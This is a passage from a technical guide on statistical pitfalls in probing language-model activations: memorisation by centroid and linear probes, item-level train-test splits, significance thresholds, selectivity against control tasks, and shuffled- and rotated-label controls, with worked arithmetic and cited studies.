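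*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) puts the number of dimensions for Llama at about 500 to 800 out of 4,096. This figure isn't directly comparable to Oskin's, because it describes what a single layer adds to the residual stream and counts the directions that explain most of the variance. An effective dimension in that range would give 87% to 92%.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compares many models by the share of directions needed to explain a given percentage of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions explain 95% of the variance in the middle layers, and the number rises again only in the last layers. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, the number declines gradually. The sharp drop in the first three coincides with a few coordinates that take huge values, up to about 8,000 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 30 to 40 in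 Llama 3. How much a centroid probe can memorise therefore depends on the model and the layer, so researchers who use the formula have to measure d_eff on their own activations.

Measuring the effective dimension of a set of activations requires first subtracting their overall average. Otherwise, a large component common to all the activations makes the effective dimension look close to 1, even though that component doesn't affect which centroid is nearest. An estimate from N activations also can't exceed N − 1, so a small sample can make it too low. For example, 400 activations that vary equally in 4,096 directions give an estimate of about 364. Subtracting 1/N from the reciprocal of the estimate approximately corrects for this.

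Whitening removes the protection that uneven variance provides. If the researcher estimates the covariance from plenty of other data, whitening makes the variance equal in all 4,096 directions, and training accuracy on random labels returns to 99.9%. If she estimates it from the same 400 examples and keeps every direction in which they vary, whitening makes the 400 points equally distant from one another, and the centroid probe perfectly fits any labelling with classes of equal size. This is a problem in models with huge coordinates, where a distance rule may need whitening to pick up a concept that varies on a smaller scale.

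A linear probe that the researcher fits without restrictions doesn't have this protection in the first place. Cover's theorem requires only general position, so directions with tiny variances are as useful for fitting as any others. The table compares how well the probes can fit random two-way labels of 4,096-coordinate activations:

| Training examples | Fitted linear probe | Centroid probe, even variance | Centroid probe, effective dimension 50 |
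|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 99.9% | 64% |
| 4,097 | 100% | 84% | 54% |
| 8,194 | 100% for half of all labellings | 76% | 53% |

A centroid probe thus memorises less than a fitted one, and much less when the variance is uneven, but it isn't immune. Many probes in practice lie between the two. Li and Subramani, for example, use ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

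Here X holds the training activations, Y holds the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. XᵀY contains the sum of the activations in each class. When λ is very large, the weights are proportional to these sums, which point in the same directions as the centroids if the classes are the same size. When λ is close to zero, the probe fits the training labels as closely as it can. If a paper reports a ridge probe without its λ, readers can't tell how much the probe could have memorised.

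When there is a real rule to learn, a classifier that memorises less can make more errors on new points. In Horner and Kühn's setting with ten examples per coordinate, Hebb's rule gets about 12% of new points wrong, while a classifier that fits all its training examples gets about 6% wrong.

### Memorising examples and memorising items

A probe that has memorised individual activations scores poorly on held-out data, but one that has memorised people can still score well if the same people appear in the test set.

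The centroid formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a researcher labels 400 people by coin toss, then trains the probe on one question about each person and tests it on another. Suppose also that the variance is evenly spread, and that half of it comes from the person and half from the wording. Including a person in the training set then shifts the score of their training question 3.2 standard deviations towards their label, and the score of their test question half as far, 1.6 standard deviations. The probe still gets 94.5% of the test questions right, although the model has no information about the labels. With six wordings per person in training, it gets about 98% right.

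If the researcher splits the data by person, the test activations have nothing in common with any particular training activation, and accuracy returns to 50%. She should split the data before any step that uses the labels, including choosing which directions to keep.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested probes on 12 word tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a word's antonym. Each input appeared in eight wordings, so Nadaf held out 20% of the inputs, in all their wordings, for testing. A random 80/20 split of the questions would have left a near copy of practically every test question in the training set. The probes were small neural networks, which can memorise more than linear probes can. Of the 591 that fitted their training data well, 426 failed on the held-out inputs.

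Splitting by input doesn't test a probe on new wordings. All eight of Nadaf's wordings occur in both the training and test sets, so the scores apply only to new inputs in familiar wordings. The items to hold out depend on the claim, so a researcher who claims that a probe works for any wording has to hold out wordings as well.

Items that appear in both the training and test sets can also push a score below chance. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about Chile, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight of them in training. If five of those eight are true, the two statements left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to call statements about Chile true will get both wrong. The more carefully the researcher has balanced true and false statements within each country, the more reliably this happens, because a surplus of either label in training leaves a shortage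 of it in the test set. A held-out accuracy well below 50% is therefore a reason to look for overlapping items. Keeping all statements about a country on the same side of the split removes the effect.

Some labels make a full split by item impossible. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". A probe can't predict "walk" unless forms of "walk" occur in its training data, so each class is nearly a single item. In the early layers of English models, these probes were 80% to 100% accurate. But probes for control tasks, which give each word form a fixed random label, did almost as well, so the high accuracy is poor evidence that the activations group words by base form.

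### Chance in small test sets

Even with a proper split, a probe with chance accuracy can score well on a small test set. On 40 two-way test examples, it gets 20 right on average, but it has a 7.7% chance of getting at least 25 right and a 4.0% chance of getting at least 26 right. The researcher therefore needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65%, for p below 0.05. But even a probe with a true accuracy of 65% will miss this threshold more than two times in five.

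Brain researchers, who often have few trials, have dealt with this problem for years. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a study by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached accuracies as high as 70% on small datasets with uninformative two-way labels. Many papers now use the threshold Combrisson and Jerbi proposed, which comes from the binomial distribution. It is the smallest number of correct answers that random guessing exceeds at most 5% of the time, given the number of examples and classes. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from electrical brain signals, gives a threshold of 58.75% for 80 two-way trials. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* gives 56% for 200 trials.

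A score has to exceed this threshold, not just reach it. For 40 examples the formula gives 25 correct answers, which has a p-value of 0.077. For 80 trials, 58.75% is 47 correct answers, and a guesser gets at least that many about 7% of the time.

The binomial calculation assumes one fixed probe and independent test examples. Cross-validation breaks the first assumption because each round trains a new probe, using examples that other rounds use for testing. The alternative is a permutation test, which repeats the whole analysis many times with shuffled labels and counts how often the score is at least as high as with the real labels. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* recommends at least 100 examples before using the binomial threshold instead of a permutation test.

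Testing several layers also raises the required score. If the 32 layers of the running example gave independent results, the chance of at least one probe getting 26 out of 40 right by guessing would be 73%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 32 is a safe correction and raises the requirement from 26 correct answers to 30.

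Test examples are not independent when several of them are about the same item. Nadaf estimates that some of the test sets contain only about 10 inputs in eight wordings each, or 80 examples. In a two-way task with 80 independent examples, 48 correct answers (60%) would be enough to reach p below 0.05. But if the probe tends to get all eight wordings of an input right or all eight wrong, the test effectively has only ten independent results, and the probe must get nine of the ten inputs right to reach the same threshold.

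## Random-label controls and selectivity

Shuffling labels, as in a permutation test, is also a useful quick check on a probe. In a shuffled-label control, the researcher permutes the labels across examples, leaves the activations unchanged and repeats the analysis. If she has three questions about each person, the three about Aníbal Ponce might get the labels "Japan", "Chile" and "Argentina".

### What shuffled labels can detect

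On new examples, a probe for shuffled labels scores at chance, whatever its size. After training, its prediction for each test example is fixed, and the shuffled test label is a random draw that has nothing to do with that prediction. If the probe assigns a share qₖ of the test examples to class k, and that class makes up a share pₖ of the labels, the expected accuracy is

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K

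With shuffled labels, expected accuracy on held-out examples is 1/K if the K classes are equally common. If they aren't, it can't exceed the share of the most common class. Neither value depends on the number of parameters, so a network with a billion weights that fits its shuffled training labels perfectly does no better on held-out examples than a centroid probe.

Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and test the probe on the real ones. When the classes are equally common, accuracy averaged over many shuffles is still at chance, but a single run can be far from it. If two classes form tight clusters, the probe can get nearly every test example right when the shuffle leaves slightly more than half of the training labels correct, and nearly every one wrong when it leaves slightly less than half correct.

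In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. They trained linear probes to predict whether five retrieved documents contained one answer to the question, no answer or two conflicting answers. With real labels, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. When they repeated the training with shuffled labels for 13 of the models, accuracy fell to between 0.326 and 0.341, with an average of 0.332 and a standard deviation of 0.013. Random guessing on their 1,435 test examples would give 0.333 with a standard deviation of 0.012.

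Huq and colleagues take this as a sign that their probes depend on meaningful labels and don't simply separate arbitrary classes. The control can't rule out that the probes simply separate arbitrary classes, because a probe that had done so perfectly in training would also have scored 0.33 on held-out questions. Their dataset is better evidence that the probes didn't memorise questions, because each question appears three times, once with each label, and all three versions are on the same side of the split.

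A shuffled-label control can catch mistakes that let test labels influence the probe. Suppose a researcher has 400 examples and uses all 400 labels to pick the ten coordinates, out of 4,096, that correlate best with the label. She then splits the data into halves for training and testing. Even if the activations are random numbers, a centroid probe on those ten coordinates will get about two-thirds of the test examples right. The control reveals the problem if she picks the coordinates again using the shuffled labels. If she keeps the coordinates she picked with the real labels, the control's accuracy falls to 50% and she won't notice the mistake. A program that accidentally tests the probe on its own training examples will also give a suspiciously high score with shuffled labels.

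Shuffling labels across questions can't detect memorization of repeated items. If one question about Ponce is in the training set and another is in the test set, shuffling gives them unrelated labels, so memorizing Ponce's label doesn't help on the test question. The centroid probe in the earlier calculation got 94.5% of its test questions right when each person had one coin-toss label, but it would get 50% with a separate coin toss for every question.

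### One arbitrary label per item

Random labels can measure how much a probe memorises about items only if each item keeps the same label whenever it recurs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced such labels for words. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

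For the control task, they drew a random tag C(v) for every distinct word v in the vocabulary, keeping the tags about as common as they are in real text. The correct answer for a sentence x₁, x₂, …, x_T is then

C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

If "dog" is randomly assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" in the training and test text has that label. A probe can predict the label only by identifying the word and applying the label it learned for that word in training. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

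The researcher trains the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on both tasks and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that used recurrent networks instead of a transformer. They trained on about 40,000 sentences of hand-annotated text and compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers. These are the results for ELMo's first layer (selectivities can differ by 0.1 from the rounded accuracies):

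| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The six probes are almost equally good at the real task but differ by up to 29 points on the control task. Even the linear probe learned arbitrary tags well enough to get 71% of the test words right.

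Researchers at the time mostly limited their probes with dropout, which sets a random part of the probe's inputs to zero during training. Dropout didn't make the neural-network probes more selective here. With 40% dropout, the probe with two hidden layers got 94.1% of the control tags right, slightly more than without dropout. Training on fewer sentences did raise selectivity for part of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words.

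The larger probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the annotators tagged "Systems" as a singular proper noun. The one-hidden-layer probe often tagged such words as plural, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" as separate signals and combined them. If so, its output partly reflects the probe's own computation and is a poor guide to how ELMo represents these words.

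Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. On the real tags, a linear probe got 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on a version of the network with untrained recurrent layers. The control accuracies were 71.2%, 65.2% and 75.7%, so the second layer was the most selective of the three, even though its accuracy on the real tags was lower than the first layer's and barely higher than the untrained network's. Hewitt and Liang propose that probes on the first layer do slightly better because they can more easily identify the word and use it to guess the tag. This is plausible, but selectivity doesn't prove it, because the control scores measure how easily a probe can recognise words in each layer, not how much the probe for real tags relied on recognising them.

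### When selectivity is negative

Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical dependencies, which meant finding the word that each word depends on (for a subject, usually its verb). For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real dependencies and 93.0% of the control ones, for a selectivity of −0.7. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe had a selectivity of about −9.

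The probe finds 92% of dependencies, so it has not failed at the real task. The control task was just easier. The dependency control is also easier than the part-of-speech control, because the probe has to memorize one of three rules for each word instead of one of 45 tags. Selectivities for dependencies and part of speech are therefore not comparable.

Control tasks are still in use. Li and Subramani ran them for their base-form probes. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity as their main measure of decodability in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They followed 12 properties of words and word sequences through the training of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points from the first step to the last. Selectivity stayed negative for two properties: the distance and direction from a word to the word it depends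 on, and a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

Selectivity can be negative, probably because word identity is easier to read from the activations than syntax. "The" can appear at many depths, so remembering the word gives a probe little help with the real labels. In the control task, "the" has one fixed label, and the training and test sentences share words, so a probe can succeed by remembering the word. The control score then overstates how much memorising contributed to the real score, and subtracting it removes too much. A probe with negative selectivity can still perform well above chance, and the negative value is not evidence that the model lacks the property. Readers need both accuracies and the chance level to distinguish such a probe from one that performs near chance.

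Selectivity can also be misleadingly high. Wang and colleagues scored probes for numerical properties, such as the logarithm of a token's frequency, by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. For some of these properties, selectivity exceeded 1, which can happen only if the control probe's R² is below zero. For example, a real R² of 0.85 and a control R² of −0.20 give a selectivity of 1.05, but the 0.20 added by the control's negative score is not evidence about the property.

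The same ambiguity affects changes over time. Wang and colleagues take a property to be learned when its selectivity rises most steeply, but selectivity can rise because the real probe improves or because the control probe gets worse. Distinguishing the two requires the raw scores, and Wang and colleagues compare their results with raw scores in an appendix.

Subtracting a control works better in another part of their study, where they measured how strongly the gradient of the model's training loss is concentrated along the directions that a probe uses. When they trained part-of-speech probes on only 1/64 to 1/4 of the data, the peak of this measure rose to 1.7–3.1 times its usual value, although the language model was the same. This rise came from the poor fit of the probes, and subtracting the value for control probes trained on equally little data removed it, bringing the peak to 0.98–1.14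 times its usual value.

### Splits that share no words

Splitting by item seems to make control tasks unnecessary, and Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue this for probes that count letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. In their tests, open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters did little better than guessing on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". But linear probes could read the correct count from the activation at the word's last token, with accuracy above 80% in most layers.

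Datta and colleagues are right that the standard control task would be uninformative for them, because no word in their test set occurs in the training set. The task would give the test words random labels that the probe had no way to learn. Control accuracy would therefore be at chance, and selectivity would just be the real accuracy minus chance. The same is true of the number-valued properties in Wang and colleagues' study, where no token or token sequence appears on both sides of the split.

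Their further conclusion, that the split makes memorisation structurally impossible, is too strong, because parts of words can recur in the test set even though whole words don't. For example, "distribution" and "contribution" may share a token. Suppose the activation at the end of a word recorded only which tokens the word contains. A probe could learn from the training words how many i's to count for each token, then add up the numbers for a new word. The knowledge of spelling would then come from the researcher's labels. Related forms such as "bubble" and "bubbles" raise a similar problem, because they count as different words but contain the same number of b's.

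A researcher could measure this with a modified control task that assigns every token a random number, labels each word with the sum of its tokens' numbers, and tests the probe on new words built from familiar tokens. If the probe did well, a high score on real letter counts could come from memorised tokens.

Datta and colleagues ran another experiment that addresses part of the objection. They trained probes to count letters within single tokens, with no token in both the training and test sets. In the early layers of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, these probes were more than 90% accurate. Tokens seen in training can't explain this accuracy, so it is good evidence that the model encodes the spelling of individual tokens. The evidence that models also combine these counts across the tokens of a word is weaker, because it depends on the split by word.

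Datta and colleagues also say that their probe has the lowest possible capacity for memorising because it is linear and has no constants. But linear probes can still memorise a lot; one reached 71% accuracy on ELMo's control tags.

When the data can hardly be split by word, as with Li and Subramani's base forms, a control task is still the most direct way to measure how much the probe could gain by memorising words.

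### Controls for position

Things other than items can also recur on both sides of a split. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the activations of models during a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They copied an activation from one token of the chain into a second run, where the prompt told the model to answer the same question immediately. If the model then gave the right answer, they labelled the activation "recovering". A linear probe had to predict this label from the activation alone.

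Across 25 tasks, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.84 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.80 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. All activations from one question were on the same side of the train-test split, but this does not control for token position, because chains from different questions share the same positions. Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could learn to estimate the position and predict the success rate there, without detecting anything else about the activation.

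Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this. In the first, all activations at a given position in the chain get the same random label, so the position plays the part that the word plays in the original control task. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position then keeps its real success rate, but it becomes random which questions recover there. These are the average AUCs:

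| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The random labels per position show that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The shuffle within positions is the more useful control, because its labels depend on position exactly as much as the real labels do. It estimates how much position contributes to the score, so it avoids subtracting too much, which a control task for words can do. Position raises the score above guessing by about 0.05 or less. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though only 0.04 for the weakest, Qwen's probe for questions about causes, whose AUC was 0.52.

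The second control, shuffling labels within positions, also works when a probe is tested on a task it wasn't trained on. Assigning one random label to each position doesn't work there, because the random labels of two tasks are unrelated. Probes trained on the real labels reached an average AUC of 0.66 on other tasks for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.52 and 0.51 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

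Neither control rules out that the probes detect easy questions. Some questions may have recovering activations throughout their chains, and shuffling labels between questions destroys that pattern. A probe that detected such questions would beat both controls without distinguishing good from bad activations within a chain. Computing the AUC separately for each question would test this. Shuffling also breaks up any runs of equal labels along a chain, whereas a cyclic shift would mostly preserve them.

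### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a fundamental objection to selectivity, based on information theory. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they argue that to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

The information that an activation R contains about a label T is

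I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation. No probe can do better than the ideal reader. If a probe gives the correct labels of new examples probability q, its average cost −log₂ q is therefore at least H(T | R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting this cost from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. From this point of view, someone who rejects an accurate probe because it isn't selective is choosing a worse measurement.

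Their second point is that the amount of information the activations contain about a word's part of speech can't show what a trained network has learned about grammar. By the data processing inequality, the activations can't contain more of this information than the text does. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. This holds for a trained network and for one with random weights.

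Researchers usually accept the mathematics but reply that probes measure how easy it is to extract a property. Training can change that even when the amount of information stays the same, just as a lion is easier to recognize in a photograph than in the photograph's raw bytes. A restriction to linear probes, or to a limited number of training examples, is then part of what the researcher is measuring, so a result applies only to the kind of probe and the amount of data that produced it.

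Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. In their setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. The sender transmits the first batch of labels without help from a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next batch, repeating this until all the labels are sent. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The total number of bits is the description length, which is short if the probe learns to predict the labels accurately from few examples.

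Suppose a dataset has three questions about each of 600 people, in random order, and each question is labelled with the person's country, one of 24. Without a probe, encoding each of the 1,800 labels takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, for a total of about 8,250 bits. If each person is instead assigned a random country, even a perfect memoriser can't predict a person's label the first time it appears. Those 600 first appearances take about 2,750 bits on average, and the rest take almost none. If the activations encode the real countries so clearly that the probe needs only 100 examples to learn them, the total is about 460 bits.

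Both probes would reach nearly perfect accuracy on further questions about the same people, so selectivity would be close to zero, but their description lengths differ by a factor of six. Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, and reported that description length is more informative than accuracy and more stable when the probe's settings change.

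## The rotated-label control step by step

Rotating a list of labels means shifting every label by the same number of places, with labels that pass the end returning to the start. The term "rotated-label control" has no settled definition, because a researcher can rotate labels along a list of class names, a list of items or a recording in time. All three controls leave the activations unchanged, but they test different things, and one can't detect memorisation at all. The calculations below for class names and items are arithmetic on simplified examples, not published findings. The tests along time come from neuroscience.

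### Rotating the names of the classes

A researcher numbers the K classes from 0 to K − 1 and adds s to every label, starting again from 0 after K − 1. With three countries and s = 1, the label Argentina becomes Japan, Japan becomes Chile, and Chile becomes Argentina.

If she does this to both the training and test labels, the centroid probe's accuracy stays exactly the same. The activations that formed Argentina's centroid now form a centroid called "Japan". An Argentine test question is still closest to that centroid, and the question's label is now "Japan" too, so a different score means the program has a bug.

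If she rotates only the training labels, the score does change. The centroids stay where they were, and the probe makes its old predictions under new names. Here are the predictions of an unrotated probe for 30 test questions:

| True country | Predicted Argentina | Predicted Japan | Predicted Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Japan | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Chile | 2 | 1 | 7 |

This probe gets 24 questions right, or 80%. After a rotation by one, a prediction of "Chile" turns into "Argentina", so the three Argentine questions that the probe had assigned to Chile become correct. The Chilean question that it had assigned to Japan also becomes correct, and everything else is wrong, which leaves 4 out of 30. A rotation by two makes the other two errors correct. Every prediction is right under exactly one rotation, if we count the rotation by zero, so the accuracies add up to one:

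A₀ + A₁ + … + A_(K−1) = 1

With ten classes and a real accuracy of 94%, the nine rotated scores add up to the remaining 6% and average 0.7%. This average follows from the 94% alone, so it adds no evidence for the probe, even though it is far below the chance level of 10%. The researcher could have read all nine scores off a table of the probe's errors without training anything. The same holds for trained probes, as long as the training treats all classes alike.

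The control therefore can't detect memorisation. The centroid probe that had memorised people's coin-toss labels got 94.5% of the test questions about them right, so it would get 5.5% right with the two labels swapped. A probe that reads a real concept with 94.5% accuracy would do the same.

The control can check whether the probe's outputs are paired with the correct concept classes. If one file numbers the countries from 0 and another numbers them from 1, the real accuracy will be close to zero and one of the rotations will score 94%.

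With two classes, the only rotation swaps the labels, which turns an accuracy of 5% into 95%. Rupa and Andy (2026) found such a case in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, where they tested whether further training had removed memorised texts, such as the MIT software licence, from language models. They trained linear probes to distinguish memorised texts from paraphrases, then tested them on a text not used to train the probes. After further training shrank the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along the probe's direction, a newly fitted probe got almost every label wrong. An auditor who looked only at the raw accuracy would conclude that the model no longer encoded the text, although swapping the probe's answers would make nearly all of them right.

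Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. They point out that choosing the better of two scores lifts even a useless probe above 50%. They also took the best of five layers, and with randomly permuted labels the resulting score exceeded 92.9% in 5% of cases. A corrected accuracy of 90% would therefore not have been significant at the 5% level in their test.

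Rotations of class names also make a poor significance test. If the real labels score highest among all K rotations, the p-value from their rank is 1/K. That is 0.042 for 24 countries and 0.1 for ten classes, so with ten classes even a perfect probe can't reach 0.05. Shuffling labels across examples doesn't have this limit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes training probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 prompts and repeating the entire procedure on 200 shuffles per layer. If none of the shuffles reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

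Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) included a closely related control in their code for *Semantic Apertures* but decided not to rely on it. They used linear probes for 100 object categories to study how well image models recognise the outline of an object wiped into a fogged mirror. The control randomly permuted the category names in the training data, so all training images of one category received the same new name, and left the test labels unchanged. They excluded it as evidence for a shuffle because it keeps each category's images together.

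The arithmetic supports their decision. If 100 names are randomly permuted, any name the probe predicts for a test image has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming the image's true name. The expected accuracy is therefore 1% whether the probe is perfect, is useless or has memorised its items, though tuning it on validation images with their original names could raise this slightly. A score of 1% would have looked like a successful shuffle. A rotation can at least be detected because its score is too low. For their most accurate probe, which got 83% of plain outlines right, the 99 rotations would average 0.17%.

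### Rotating labels across items

To measure memorisation, the researcher has to shift labels from person to person. Every question about a person, in training and in testing, then gets that person's new label. The result depends heavily on the order of the list. Here are 12 people from four countries, A to D, with the labels shifted by one place:

| Order of the list | Real labels | Labels after the shift | Unchanged |
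|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by country | A A A B B B C C C D D D | D A A A B B B C C C D D | 8 |
| Interleaved | A B C D A B C D A B C D | D A B C D A B C D A B C | 0 |
| Random | C A D D B A C B A D C B | B C A D D B A C B A D C | 1 |

In the sorted list, eight people keep their labels, and each rotated class still has two members from its original country. A probe trained on these labels learns the real countries, with some noise. The problem is worse in larger datasets, which often come sorted by class. If the 600 people in the running example are sorted by country, shifting the labels by one place leaves 576 of them unchanged.

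In the interleaved list, every label changes, but all the people from A get label D, all those from B get label A, and so on. This only renames the classes in both training and testing, so the score is the same as with the real labels. With either list, the control would score about as well as the real labels, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that her probe had memorised people.

Only the random order breaks the link between labels and countries. About two of the 12 people will keep their labels by chance. The control is then much like control tasks that give every item one arbitrary label, except that the rotation keeps the class sizes exactly equal. A single order gives at most 11 different shifts of 12 people, but the researcher can draw another order.

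A simplified model shows how well a probe can do on meaningless classes. Suppose each activation is the sum of a country part, shared by everyone from the same country, and a personal part, shared by all questions about the same person. All these parts are at right angles to one another. Each country part has squared length a, and each personal part has squared length b.

The researcher numbers the three people in each country. She shifts the first person's label by one country, the second's by two and the third's by three. The class now called "A" contains one person each from B, C and D. The other classes are mixed in the same way, so the new classes have no meaning.

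Each rotated centroid averages three people, so it contains one-third of each person's country part and personal part. Its dot product with a new question about one of those people is a/3 + b/3. Two of the other classes also include someone from that person's country, so their dot products are a/3. The last class includes no one from that country, so its dot product is zero. All four centroids are equally long, so the probe picks the class with the largest dot product, which is the person's own meaningless class, by a margin of b/3. If questions didn't vary in any other way, even a tiny personal part would give the probe 100% accuracy. Real questions also differ in wording, so b/3 has to be large enough to outweigh those differences.

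Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025) demonstrated this effect in brain recordings in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*. They examined a public dataset in which ten people each saw 72 images from six categories of object, 72 times per image, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Of the 19 papers that had used the dataset, 18 appeared to train and test their classifiers on responses to the same images.

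Kilgallen and colleagues relabelled the images into "pseudocategories" with no meaningful difference between them. Every classifier they tried could still decode the pseudocategories when the same images appeared in training and testing. They note that the method could be used to support pseudoscientific claims, such as that extrasensory perception exists. To measure the effect on the real categories, they tested each trained classifier on new responses to images used in training and on responses to new images. They estimate that repeated images made the published models' accuracies too high by 4.46% to 7.42%, but the real categories were still decodable to some extent.

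### Why held-out scores can fall below chance

If the researcher leaves the tested person out of training, the rotated classes score 0% in the simplified model, not the 25% one might expect.

Without the tested person, their rotated class has no one from their country, while two of the other classes still have one person each. The country part therefore pulls the question towards those two wrong classes. The person's own class also averages two people instead of three. Personal parts cancel out less in a smaller average, so this centroid is longer and lies further from the question.

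The table gives the score of the correct class minus that of its best rival, with the scores calculated as for any centroid probe:

| Labels | Same people in training and testing | Tested person left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Real countries | a + b/3 | a − b/12 |
| Rotated classes | b/3 | −(5a + b)/12 |

For a = 1 and b = 3, the margins in the first column are 2 and 1, so the probe classifies everything correctly with either set of labels. In the second column, the margins are 0.75 and −0.67, so the probe gets everything right with the real labels and everything wrong with the rotated ones. This 100-point difference in accuracy overstates the evidence for the real labels, because random guessing would score 25%.

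Kilgallen and colleagues recommend leaving out one image from each class at a time where this is feasible. In the 12-person example, leaving out one person from each rotated class would make all the centroids equally long again, but it wouldn't bring the score back to 25%, because the tested person's class would still contain no compatriots.

The effect is much weaker in larger datasets with randomly assigned labels. Of the other 11 people in the example, two share the tested person's label, and each of the other labels belongs to three people. If a probe copied a compatriot's label, its expected accuracy under a random assignment would be 2/11, or 18%. With 600 people and 24 labels, it would be 24/599, or 4.0%, almost the same as the 4.2% chance level.

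Görgen and colleagues found the same kind of error in a brain-imaging analysis that scored below chance. The experimenters had balanced the order of presentation across the whole dataset, but not within each cross-validation fold. The test data therefore had the opposite imbalance to the training data, as with the balanced statements about Chile. Görgen and colleagues reproduced the effect with one-dimensional data, so it doesn't depend on many coordinates. Cross-validated distances between classes have the same problem and come out negative. The solution is to balance the order within every fold.

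This arithmetic may also explain part of the reversal that Rupa and Andy saw. They trained each probe on all but one text. If the differences between memorised texts and their paraphrases nearly cancelled out across all the texts, the difference for the omitted text would point the opposite way from the average of the others. The probe would then mistake that text for its paraphrase, and the paraphrase for the text, even if memorised texts no longer had any direction in common.

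A control that shuffles only the training labels can also score below chance. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports such a control for probes that read an object's angle of rotation from vision-language models. No object appears in both training and testing. On a scale where uniform guessing scores 0, the three models scored 28.4 to 38.9 with the real labels and −6.2, −4.3 and −3.8 with permuted ones. The large drop supports the claim that the probes rely on the labelled angles, but the last few points below zero don't add to that support. Unequal class sizes could have caused the negative scores, as could a few unlucky shuffles, especially if all three models received the same permuted labels.

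### Rotating labels along time

Labels recorded over time often come in runs, and so do the signals that a probe reads. Shuffling the labels breaks up their runs, which makes the control too easy to beat. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and both the labels and a useless probe's predictions stay the same for stretches of 50 moments. The accuracy then depends on only 20 independent stretches, and its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points. Shuffling the 1,000 labels gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so an accuracy of 60% looks impossible to reach by luck even though it is quite common.

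*Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation* classified brain recordings from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by whether the patient was responding to treatment. Each patient's labels came in long blocks. The researchers ran one test with shuffled labels and another with each patient's labels rotated by a random amount, because shuffling alone would exaggerate the gap between the real score and the control.

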